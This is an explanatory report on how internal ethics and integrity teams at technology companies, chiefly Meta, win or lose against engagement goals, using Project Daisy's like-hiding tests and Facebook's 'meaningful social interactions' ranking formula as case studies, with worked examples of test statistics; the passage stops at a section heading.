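# Internal ethics teams at technology companies: why interventions against growth interests succeed or fail, and what happens to the people who run them

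## What internal ethics teams do and where they sit

An internal ethics team is a group of employees whose job is to find and reduce the harm their company's products do. Very few companies use that name. The *Mission & Vision* statement of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who do this work, lists trust and safety, health, integrity, community safety, anti-abuse and security engineering as titles for what the institute considers one job. The people who do it include engineers, data scientists, designers, researchers and policy specialists, and they work on problems ranging from spam and impersonation to child safety and human trafficking.

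Much of this work causes no conflict inside the company. Few managers object to a spam filter, for example, because it makes the product nicer to use. Conflict arises over harms that a product causes while working as its designers intended, because an intervention (a change to a product made to reduce harm) may then reduce use of the product or delay its release.

### The main kinds of team

At social media companies, this work is often called integrity. An integrity team reduces harmful content, abuse and manipulation, partly by removing content and partly by changing how the product ranks and spreads it. Facebook's Civic Integrity team, for example, began after the 2016 US election as an "election integrity" team working on political misinformation, hate speech and attacks on democracy, a former member recalled in a transcript published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2021). By late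 2020 it had roughly 300 people, according to The Information.

Trust and safety is the broader term. These teams write and enforce the rules on what users may do, according to *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team* from the Trust & Safety Professional Association. They exist at marketplaces, dating apps and many other services besides social networks. Zoom had one person doing the job early in 2020 and built a formal team that spring. Sahar Massachi, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, told a podcast quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2022) that "trust and safety" suggests moderation and policy staff, while "integrity" suggests design and product. The titles overlap considerably, and Shulruff and Menking (2026) judge in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that "trust and safety" is winning out as the name for the field.

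A user well-being team studies how a product affects its users, including their sleep, their self-image, how much bullying they experience and whether they can stop using it. Instagram had such a team within its own organisation. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, began reporting directly to the parent company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, under a reorganisation announced in *A Note From Mark Zuckerberg* (Zuckerberg, 2019).

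Responsible AI teams review products that contain machine-learning models, meaning software that learns its behaviour from data. They look for problems in the training data, unfair treatment of some groups, and models whose decisions nobody can explain well enough for their intended use. One example, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, dates from 2019 and sits on the legal and public-affairs side of the company. AI safety teams, at companies that build the most capable models, test those models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up one called Preparedness in 2023. Under the procedure OpenAI published that year, the team's findings went to an internal advisory group, which made recommendations to the company's leadership.

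Where a team sits in a company affects whose interests it has to consider. According to TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, the head of a central team most often reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the chief legal officer. Reporting to the chief executive signals that the work is a priority. A team under the chief operating officer is close to the business, but may be overruled when safety conflicts with revenue. A team under the chief legal officer tends to focus on compliance and may have little influence on new products. Some companies have no central team and place safety staff in each business unit. Those staff are closer to design decisions, but they report to the person whose targets their advice might hurt. These are plausible rules of thumb from practitioners rather than measurements.

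Meta, called Facebook until 2021, put integrity and growth under the same executive. Javier Olivan had run Facebook's growth team before taking over a group that covered ads, security and growth (Fortune, 2018). Mark Zuckerberg's 2019 note listed "safety and integrity, analytics, growth, and ads" among Olivan's responsibilities. *A Note From Mark Zuckerberg* (2022) again included integrity, growth and ads when Olivan became chief operating officer. Under this arrangement, one executive could settle disputes between integrity and growth staff, which isn't possible at many companies, but that executive had made his career in growth.

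### Why engagement became the common measure

Most people pay nothing to use Facebook or Instagram. The money comes from marketers, who pay each time Meta shows a user an ad (an impression) or each time a user takes an action such as clicking, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators. In the first quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $55.0 billion of the company's $56.3 billion in revenue. In the third quarter, it brought in $63.06 billion of $64.60 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). On an average day that September, 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps.

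Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by their average price. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more per ad on average, which accounts for the 33% growth in advertising revenue it reported (1.19 × 1.12 ≈ 1.33). The price depends on demand from advertisers and on how well the ads work. The number of ads depends on how many people open the apps, how long they stay, and how densely Meta places ads in what they see. Meta attributed the especially fast growth in the number of ads in Asia-Pacific to more users, more engagement and more frequent ads.

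Engagement means measured use of a product, such as time spent, sessions, comments, or daily users. Managers judge a growth team by how many people use a product and how often. Its staff work on things like sign-up pages, invitations to friends, notifications, and expansion into new countries. They do not sell ads, but when they increase use, the advertising business has more ad space to sell.

Engagement is also more practical than most other measures because a company can count it for every user, every day, so any team can find out within weeks whether a change affected it. Harm is much harder to count. Some harms are rare, some take years to appear, and many become visible only if somebody asks users about them. An employee who wants to show results by the end of the year will therefore find it easier to show a gain in use than a reduction in harm. One interviewee in *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf,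 Moss and boyd, 2019) said that technology workers are rewarded for revenue, "launching things", clicks and time spent. At nearly every meeting of ethics staff that the researchers attended, people discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews.

Engagement can still be a useful measure, because people return to products they value. But Massachi compares years of tuning a product for engagement to climbing a hill. Once engineers have adjusted every setting to maximise growth, the product is at the top, and nearly any change made for another reason moves it downhill, lowering engagement. If an integrity team wins approval for such a change anyway, every other team can then easily improve its own figures by reversing it, perhaps without knowing why it was made. On this account, an intervention needs defending long after the company has adopted it. The argument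 assumes that the product is close to its peak, so it fits a mature social network better than a new app.

The interest looks somewhat different at an AI company, which earns money mainly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay for how much they use a model. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours, and every answer uses computing power that the company must pay for, so an extra hour of use is worth less to it than to a seller of ads. The company still needs subscribers to renew, which gives it a reason to make its chatbot agreeable.

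Timing matters more. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and Microsoft as racing to develop the most advanced models. Zuckerberg told investors, in remarks printed by Fortune (2025), that whichever company first built an AI agent able to work as a mid-level engineer would have "a meaningful advantage" in using it for further AI research. If that is right, the advantage of being first grows over time, and a safety team that asks for another month of tests is asking the company to risk losing it.

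### Tests, launch reviews and defaults

Suppose a video app plays clips continuously, and the well-being team wants it to pause after an hour. Engineers would normally begin with an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users who get a change with users who don't. They might turn the pause on for 1% of users, leave it off for another 1%, and compare the two groups after a few weeks. Because users were assigned at random, any difference too large to be random variation is very probably an effect of the pause. The engineers might find that users with the pause watch fewer videos, and perhaps that fewer of them report losing sleep.

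The results then go to a launch review, the meeting or process in which managers decide whether to ship a tested change to all users. An A/B test can measure the size of an effect, but managers still have to judge how many minutes of viewing a better night's sleep is worth.

They may also have to choose a default setting. The app could pause after an hour unless the user turns the pause off, or it could offer the pause as an option in a menu. The company could truthfully say it had introduced a pause in either case, but most people leave most settings alone, so the pause would reach nearly every user if it were on by default and very few if they had to turn it on.

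### Advising, requiring a review and blocking a launch

Two teams with the same title may have quite different powers at that launch review. The weakest is the power to advise. A vice president set up Meta's Responsible Innovation team in 2018, and by 2022 it had around two dozen staff, including engineers and ethics experts. Its purpose was to help product teams "proactively surface and address potential harms", according to its founder, quoted by Taylor (2022) in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. Even very good advice of this kind can have no effect. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an account of interviews with ethics workers by the communication researcher Sanna Ali and colleagues, describes product teams that declined to work with ethics staff at all, others that called them in just before a launch,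 and managers who refused requests for delay.

Some ethics teams can require a review, so they do not have to wait for a product team to consult them. Stanford HAI describes companies where product teams must complete an impact assessment early in development, which the ethics team then reads. If the product has a sensitive use, such as decisions on bail or sentencing, the two teams examine together whether it could treat some groups unfairly. If it could, the ethics team stays involved until the end. This process gives the ethics team information and time that advisers often lack, but it does not determine which team gets its way when they disagree. Ali warns that product teams may tick the boxes for steps they were willing to take anyway and ignore the questions that need real thought.

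If a team has the power to block, a product cannot launch without its consent. A manager who disagrees has to persuade the team or appeal to somebody senior to both. Ali argues that ethics workers need authority to get necessary fixes made before release. The 5Rights Foundation's *Advancing Trust & Safety* (2025) argues that agreed protocols and professional standards would give trust and safety teams "authority to act". Both arguments suggest that teams do not generally have this authority. Even a team that can block a launch answers to a chief executive who can overrule it or change its remit.

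A team's authority may also vary by task. In the central model that TSPA describes, trust and safety staff are responsible for the rules and their enforcement but only advise on the design of new products. Such a team could delete a harmful post but have no authority over the recommendation system that spread it.

### Expansion, contraction and the charge of ethics washing

By the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies already had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026). After a run of scandals, companies added more teams and new job titles. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the hiring of ethics staff partly to evidence of racial bias in facial recognition and to the role in the 2016 US election of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook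 users' data. This growth reversed from 2022 as companies cut costs. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team that September and, as Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported, merged the unit that moderated ads with the one that moderated users' posts. Citron and Waldman think the field is changing rather than collapsing, with paperwork for regulators replacing broader efforts to make products safe. A reply in Tech Policy Press argues that the recent harms come from companies' lack of concern about consequences, not from a culture of compliance.

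Even while the teams were growing, critics suspected them of "ethics washing", meaning that companies published principles and hired ethics staff to look responsible while building what they would have built anyway. The charge is partly justified, since companies did announce commitments that their ethics staff had no authority to carry out, but it does not fit every team. According to The Information, Facebook's Civic Integrity staff were at the centre of the company's disputed decisions on how to treat politicians' posts. One person whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out customers her company should not serve.

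Many of the failures also have a less sinister explanation. A gap between the policy an organisation announces and what it does, which sociologists call decoupling, can open without anyone intending to deceive. Ali compares this to a school principal who states a policy but has little control over what happens in each classroom. The leaders of a technology company may believe in their principles and still leave every product team with targets that conflict with them. A sincere company may also limit what it will give up for safety. Another of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". That is a reason to employ an ethics team, but also to stop listening to it when its proposals cost more than they seem likely to save.

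Outsiders have trouble telling these explanations apart because companies publicise their principles and the changes they adopt, but seldom publish the proposals they turn down. Meta is the main exception, because employees leaked some of its internal documents and courts unsealed others.

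## How a proposed change is tested and decided

One of the best-documented proposals in Meta's leaked files is Project Daisy, a plan to stop showing Instagram users how many likes other people's posts had. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the test results to US regulators, Congress and the press in 2021. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper by Harvard researchers, later set them out. Lawyers for school districts suing Meta and three other companies quoted more internal messages about Daisy in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The lawyers chose messages that help their clients, so the brief is good evidence of what individual employees wrote but weaker evidence of what most people at Meta thought.

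### The idea and the prototype

Instagram announced in April 2019 that it would test a feed without public like counts. That November, its head, Adam Mosseri, said the idea was to "depressurize Instagram, make it less of a competition" and was really about young people, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*.

Instagram's researchers had some grounds for thinking that like counts caused stress. Many teenagers and young adults told them they worried about how many likes they would get and deleted posts that got few. In one survey, 37% of teenagers said they had abandoned a post before publishing partly because they thought it wouldn't get enough likes or comments. That finding also gave the company a commercial reason to try hiding the counts, since Instagram needs people to post. Internal documents mention a reputational reason as well, which was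 that the change, known as Daisy, would signal that the company "cares about wellbeing".

Facebook's researchers were meanwhile studying social comparison, or how people judge themselves against others. Their internal paper from June 2019, obtained by the Indian news site The Wire, drew on surveys in 18 countries and 46 interviews. The researchers expected hiding likes to reduce comparison most in the United States and India, but most people they interviewed in India firmly opposed removing the counts. They therefore suggested a milder change, capping the number of reactions a viewer could see. The Wire thinks this research may have led to the feature for hiding likes, but Instagram had announced its test two months earlier, so the paper can at most have influenced what came later.

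The prototype hid the count from viewers but still showed it to the person who had posted. One participant in Instagram's research said, "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped".

### What the test cost

Instagram gave the prototype to 12% of its monthly users from 14 November to 25 December 2019. It ran this as a network test. Such tests usually assign whole clusters of connected users to the same version, because hiding counts can relieve an author only if the author's friends have the new version too. The main results, as the Harvard case study gives them, were these:

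| Measure | Change | Margin (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 | −1.9% to −0.1% |
| Ad clicks | −0.923% | ±0.295 | −1.218% to −0.628% |
| Ad impressions in the feed | −0.060% | ±0.189 | −0.249% to +0.129% |
| Time spent, all users | −0.290% | ±0.235 | −0.525% to −0.055% |
| Time spent, teenagers | −0.185% | ±0.485 | −0.670% to +0.300% |
| Comments, all users | −2.132% | ±0.696 | −2.828% to −1.436% |

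The estimated effect has a margin of error because two random groups always differ a little, even if the company treats them identically. Analysts usually set the margin so that the range it covers contains the true effect in about 95 of every 100 tests. If the range includes zero, the test hasn't established that the change had any effect.

The range for revenue only just excludes zero. If hiding likes had no effect on revenue, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. So the loss was probably real, but Instagram's estimate of its size was very imprecise. For a hypothetical app that earns $20 billion a year, the best estimate of the annual loss would be $200 million, but anything from $20 million to $380 million would fit the data. A manager might accept a loss of $20 million without much argument but refuse one of $380 million.

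The fall in ad clicks was much more certain, at about three times its margin of error. Impressions barely moved, so Instagram showed roughly as many ads as before and people clicked on fewer of them. One plausible reason is that a high like count makes an ad look worth attention, as it does for an ordinary post. A participant in Instagram's research said they might read a meme they would otherwise scroll past if it had a hundred thousand likes.

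Daisy was meant for teenagers, and the test found no clear drop in how many of them used Instagram each day, how often they opened it, or how long they stayed. They gave fewer likes and wrote fewer comments. The company had hoped they would post more, but the result was inconclusive, since their posts to the feed rose by 14.4% with a margin of error of 29.5 percentage points either way.

### Two readings of the benefit

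Instagram also surveyed users before the test, during its third week, and in early January. About 2,700 younger users in each group answered, a tiny fraction of the people whose behaviour the company was logging.

By January, younger users with hidden counts compared their likes with other people's less often than the control group did, averaging 2.44 against 2.64. The scores appear to run from 1 to 5, as they did in Facebook's parallel survey. These users also cared somewhat less about how many likes they received (2.80 against 2.92), and gave more favourable answers when asked whether hiding counts would make Instagram better or worse for them personally (3.30 against 3.12). But the two groups gave practically the same answer when asked how good they had felt while looking at their feed (3.51 and 3.52).

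The Harvard researchers conclude that Daisy made likes less important to teenagers and had positive effects on their well-being. But Facebook employees told Mark Zuckerberg in a 2020 slide, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported the slide and said that Daisy hadn't improved life for teenagers.

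These accounts differ mostly because they are based on different questions. Daisy reduced how much people compared likes, as its designers intended, but it did not measurably change how people felt in general. The Harvard wording slightly overstates the result, since the "positive effects" were largely users' opinions of the feature. The slide is accurate, but its standard was demanding for a change that removed one number from the screen. Even the effects the survey detected were small. The case study lists an effect size of 0.07 for both caring about likes and comparing them, on a measure where researchers usually call 0.1 small. Older users benefited less, and in the third week those with hidden counts felt slightly worse than the control group.

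The company got better evidence after the planned launch date. In March and April 2020, it surveyed about 100,000 people and matched their answers with what they had seen on Instagram. Its researchers concluded that hiding like counts reduced negative social comparison (comparing oneself with others and feeling worse) by 2%.

### From the readout to a menu setting

After a test, the team writes a readout, which is a document or set of slides that gives managers the results and a recommendation. Senior managers rarely go through the underlying data, so the wording of a readout can affect the decision. In one case, which came up at a trial in August 2026, members of Instagram's teen well-being team complained in a chat that company lawyers were rewriting slides meant for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. According to MLex (2026), the lawyers replaced a statement that teenagers and parents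 "are worried about social media" with one that they "care deeply" about it. One team member warned that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions".

Daisy's researchers tentatively recommended launching it on Instagram from 3 March 2020. They admitted that their findings did not strongly support this and called the case for shipping "a judgment call". They had found a probable loss of revenue, a small improvement in how people thought about likes, and no detectable change in general well-being. Meta had not agreed on how much revenue to give up for a given benefit to users, so a longer test alone would not have settled the matter.

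They cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" and the chance to define Instagram's values as reasons to launch. According to Wells and colleagues, executives discussing how to present the results to Zuckerberg also wrote that press and parents would see a launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. Some of this was plainly public relations, since the launch plan included making sure that the parent company got the credit. But reputation was also the only benefit of Daisy that mattered to the business, so staff who wanted the change for other reasons had a strong incentive to mention it.

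The case for hiding likes was weaker on Facebook than on Instagram. Facebook told reporters about a limited test in September 2019 (Thorbecke, 2019, *Facebook tests hiding likes to see if it will change how people*). It ran the test only in Australia. Revenue changed by −0.23% (±2.29 points), a result too imprecise to distinguish a 2% loss from a 2% gain. Sessions fell by 0.45% (±0.28). Teenagers responded much as they had on Instagram, but older users had not worried much about likes before the test. The researchers recommended dropping the project on Facebook because likes were "not a top concern for people" and Daisy did not "meaningfully move the concern".

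Teenagers made up about 5% of Facebook's users. The Harvard researchers object that the company gave a vulnerable minority less weight because it was a minority. That is a fair criticism of a decision based on averages, though it supports hiding counts for teenagers better than for everyone.

Daisy did not launch on Instagram in March either. Zuckerberg had reviewed it in February. According to the school districts' brief, he wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes but was "unconvinced" that a complete rollout would be positive. Another internal document said Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had brought to that review. Staff then considered whether to launch Daisy with adjustments and more research or block it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue, according to the Harvard paper.

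The districts' lawyers, quoting an internal document, argue that Meta retreated because Daisy was "pretty negative to FB metrics". Their figures for ad revenue and time spent match those that Haugen leaked, so there is little doubt that Daisy reduced both. Meta's motive is less certain, because Zuckerberg could also have doubted the benefit of the change. A former trust and safety analyst told the Harvard researchers that nothing with such implications for advertising would pass without approval from senior management, "namely Mark". The analyst had left by the end of 2019 and so was describing how the company generally worked.

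In April 2021 Instagram and Facebook changed their tests to let users hide like counts on their own posts, hide them on everyone else's, or leave them visible (Abril, 2021, *Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?*). The company released these options in May, about 14 months after the date the researchers had proposed. In *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook*, Meta explained that it let everyone choose because people and experts had found hidden counts "beneficial for some and annoying to others".

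Counts stayed visible by default, and a user had to find a switch in the settings menu to hide them on other people's posts. According to internal documents that the districts' lawyers cite, only 0.72% of users turned the controls on after the launch, fewer than Meta had predicted. Among young Instagram users, 3.48% did so between January 2023 and March 2025. Because so few people used the controls, Meta avoided nearly all of the revenue loss. If the 0.72% were typical users, a 1% loss would shrink to about 0.007%. The benefit to users would shrink in the same proportion, and perhaps further, because an author's friends would mostly still see the count.

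Whether Meta launched Daisy therefore depends on what counts as Daisy. The feature exists and works, but the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) put this history under the heading "Vetoing 'Project Daisy'" in its lawsuit against the company.

### Why these tests favour growth

Nobody has to cheat for a test like this to favour engagement. Part of the reason is arithmetic. The margin for the difference between two groups is

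margin = 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people measured in each group, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which describe how widely individual results spread around the average. The factor 1.96 gives the usual 95% level. For a yes-or-no question that a share p of people answer "yes" to, s² is p(1 − p). Because the number of people sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many of them.

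Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers. A company tests an intervention and surveys 5,000 users in each group, of whom about 20% report some harm, such as feeling worse about their bodies. The margin is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/5,000 + 0.2 × 0.8/5,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

Now suppose the intervention cuts the share of users who report the harm from 20% to 19%, which would spare a million people on an app with 100 million users. The survey would most likely show a fall of about one point, give or take 1.6, and the team would have to report no significant effect. A test of this size would detect the improvement only about one time in four.

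The same company logs time spent automatically, for 10 million users in each group. Say the average is 30 minutes a day and the standard deviation is also 30 minutes. The margin is then

1.96 × √(30²/10,000,000 + 30²/10,000,000) ≈ 0.026 minutes,

which is under two seconds, or roughly 0.1% of the average. The survey's margin of 1.6 points is 8% of the 20% it is trying to measure. So the company can measure the cost of the intervention about eighty times more precisely than the benefit, and a launch review will hear of a definite loss and an uncertain gain even when both are real.

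Daisy's margin of error for time spent was 0.235 points, wider than in the example, even though the test covered 12% of Instagram's monthly users, far more than 20 million people. The network design is probably the reason, since friends tend to behave alike and a cluster of a thousand friends therefore yields less information than a thousand strangers. Well-being was still measured less precisely than time spent or revenue. If individual answers to the well-being question had a standard deviation of about one point, the survey's margin was around 0.05 points on an average of 3.5, or 1.5%, though percentages of a survey score are only a rough guide because the scale is arbitrary. Instagram could therefore have missed a 1% improvement in how young people felt while barely detecting a 1% loss of revenue. "No movement" in well-being meant that any movement was too small for this survey to detect.

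A company can measure harm more precisely by surveying more people. In the invented example, about 25,000 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the one-point fall, and Instagram surveyed four times that many people in the spring of 2020. Surveys have drawbacks, since they interrupt people and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Still, how precisely a company measures harm depends partly on how much it is willing to spend. One Meta employee complained that survey measures "don't have a level playing ground with behavioral metrics like sessions".

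A short test makes the problem worse. Six weeks is long enough to measure a fall in ad clicks, but a teenager's body image may take years to change. The Daisy surveys slightly hint at a growing effect, since the gap between the groups in how often younger users compared likes widened from 0.16 points in the third week to 0.20 in January. That change could easily be chance. The early losses might also shrink as users and advertisers adapt to hidden counts. A longer test would reduce both uncertainties but delay the launch.

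The decision also depends on which teams' metrics a change affects. Daisy lowered ad clicks and sessions, which particular teams had promised to raise, so those teams had good reason to object at the launch review. No product or advertising team had a target for reducing how often teenagers compared their likes. "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses," a former Instagram researcher told the Wall Street Journal.

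New products also need less evidence to launch than interventions do. Mosseri testified in February 2026 that Instagram sometimes, but not always, tests new products for safety when it rolls them out, Good Morning America reported. Daisy's supporters, by contrast, had to show that their change helped before it could become the default. Some of them concluded that the bar for well-being improvements was "too high to be achievable". One doubted that any broad well-being change could ship if Daisy could not, even with so much research and publicity behind it.

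### Meta's reply

Meta responds that some proposed changes don't help users. Mosseri told reporters in May 2021 that hiding likes had less effect than the company had expected on how people felt and how much they used Instagram, and that it was "pretty polarizing". A few months later, he told the Wall Street Journal that turning a feature off can easily make things worse by accident.

The data support this reply more than Meta's critics usually acknowledge. Younger users with hidden counts found it harder to see which posts were popular, with a score of 3.34 against 3.51, and the case study lists the same effect size for this as for the drop in comparing likes. So the test found a downside for users about as large as the benefit, apart from any downside for Meta. A company that shipped every well-meant proposal on such evidence would sometimes annoy many people with no overall benefit.

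Ben Grosser, an artist and researcher who has built tools to hide social media counts since 2012, disputes the finding that likes matter little. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he writes that users of his tools reported feeling less anxious and less competitive. But those users had sought out a way to hide the numbers, so they were probably the people most bothered by them. His evidence fits Mosseri's description of a change that some people like very much and others don't.

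The reply is weaker as a defence of Meta's default. "Beneficial for some and annoying to others" is an argument for letting people choose, and Meta could have offered the same choice with counts hidden at the start. It could also have hidden them by default only for teenagers, whose time on Instagram had not measurably fallen in the test. Meta later agreed to a similar measure in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, switching off like counts on teenagers' own posts. Fortune (2026) reported that Mosseri said in court in 2026 that decisions which profit the company but are poor for people's well-being are not good for it "over the long run". That may well be true, but the six-week Daisy test was too short to measure long-run effects.

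## Safety changes that shipped although they reduced engagement

Instagram's Project Daisy stalled after it cut time spent by about 0.3% in a test. Two years earlier, the same company had shipped a change that, by its own estimate, cut time spent on Facebook by 5%. So changes that reduce engagement more aren't always harder to get approved. The best evidence on changes that shipped covers Facebook's News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that users see when they open the app, from 2017 to 2021. Much of it comes from the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed.

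### The cut in viral video

In late 2017, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would favour videos that led people to interact over ones they merely watched. The company then changed its video recommendations. In its results for the quarter, Facebook (2018) estimated that its changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg put the loss at about 5% of total time spent (*META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*). Averaged over 1.4 billion daily users, that is about two minutes a day each, out of roughly 43.

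The number of people using Facebook each day still rose over the quarter, from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). In the United States and Canada it fell from 185 million to 184 million, Computerworld New Zealand's *Facebook registers dip in time spent on site* reported. Facebook's shares fell by more than 4% in after-hours trading, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Swells to 1.4 Billion Daily Users in Q4*. Investors may have disliked the drop in time spent on the site, but Facebook had also missed analysts' forecast for daily users, so the fall in its shares can't be attributed to the video change.

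The benefit to users is much less clear. Facebook told investors how many hours it had given up, but gave no comparable figure for well-being. Zuckerberg presented the lost hours as evidence of good intentions, telling investors, "That's how serious we are about this."

The company also had a commercial reason to act. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Some staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook's data scientists never fully explained the decline but concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. Facebook therefore gave up one kind of engagement partly in the hope of recovering another.

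Facebook did not keep the policy everywhere. In April 2018, staff found that the new approach to ranking was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company had chosen a content mix with more video for 11 countries, according to Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

### How "meaningful social interactions" came to reward anger

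Zuckerberg announced the new approach, a much bigger change, in January 2018. Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), mainly exchanges between friends and relatives. He warned that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would probably fall. Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, said Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent.

The idea came from the product side rather than from an integrity team. News Feed adopted the goal in November 2017, and its staff had little more than a month to turn it into a formula. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments to predict how much more people would post as a result. The formula's weights therefore reflected both what users valued and what led them to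 post more.

Metz gives the points from the internal note as follows:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report slightly different point values for replies to invitations. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

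To rank a post, Facebook had to estimate these actions before they happened. Leaving out the many other parts of the system, the calculation was

score = sum of (probability of each action × its points × closeness).

Suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photograph or another friend's post attacking a politician. With invented probabilities, and a closeness of 1 for both, the scores would be:

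| Action | Photograph: probability | Photograph: score | Political post: probability | Political post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reaction emoji | 2% | 0.10 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Total | | 0.60 | | 1.55 |

The political post scores much higher than the photograph, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. The formula gives a five-word comment 30 points whether it is a compliment or an insult, and people write a lot of comments when they are arguing.

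The closeness figure partly offset this. If the political post came from a member of the same group, its score would halve to about 0.78, still above the photograph's. If it came from a stranger, its score would drop to about 0.47, below the photograph's. The formula favoured friends over strangers, as Zuckerberg had promised, and according to one internal memo, users considered posts from close connections more meaningful. But the formula gave a friendly conversation no advantage over a family quarrel.

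Publishers and political parties soon adapted to the change. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while other material struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti was not neutral, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change. But a Facebook researcher checked that November and found that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

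In April 2019, two other researchers reported what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is only one team's estimate, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame Facebook. Still, parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. An outside firm found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages rose by 43%, but this is weaker evidence because it covers the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence.

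Facebook tested MSI three times on a subset of users before launching it. The tests could measure how users behaved when their feeds changed, but they were badly suited to predicting how publishers would respond. A newspaper has little reason to write angrier headlines for the small share of its readers in a test, and the incentive becomes strong only when the new ranking applies to nearly all of them. A/B tests generally have this weakness when a change alters other people's incentives, and a longer test on the same small group would not fix it.

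Whether MSI reduced engagement depends on the measure. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and daily use mostly improved. According to the internal research note described by Metz, MSI increased daily users, revenue and time spent looking at News Feed. Both accounts may be right, since time in the feed can rise while time elsewhere on Facebook falls. Either way, Facebook lost much less than Zuckerberg's announcement had suggested. Although MSI was meant to improve well-being, the ranking team also judged it by its effect on usage, and by early 2019 had concluded that it "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

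Responding to the reporting, Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. The company added in a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media. These are fair answers to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but they don't address the narrower finding by Facebook's own researchers that the ranking gave angry and misleading posts more reach.

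### Taking the points away from anger

Facebook eventually fixed part of the formula. It originally gave the angry emoji five points, like the other reactions, although one employee had asked whether this would fill the feed with controversy. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021), summarising The Washington Post. The company cut the emoji to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* reported that love and sad reactions ended up worth two likes each.

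After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. They were as active on Facebook as before, so the trade-off staff had argued about for years did not exist on this measure. The change also did the company little political harm. In July 2020, the team had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable".

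The repair was limited. In the invented example above, removing every point for anger lowers the political post's score from 1.55 to 1.25, still more than double the photograph's, because most of the post's points come from comments.

Integrity staff had also tried lowering the scores of individual harmful posts. But some scores were as high as a billion, so halving them left the posts at the top of the feed. An employee calculated in October 2019 that even a 90% cut would barely matter for some posts, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. If the ranking system has multiplied a post's score by 300, for example, a 90% cut still leaves it at 30 times its original value. The integrity team could achieve much more by changing the formula, but it needed the agreement of the people who ran News Feed.

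### Downstream MSI

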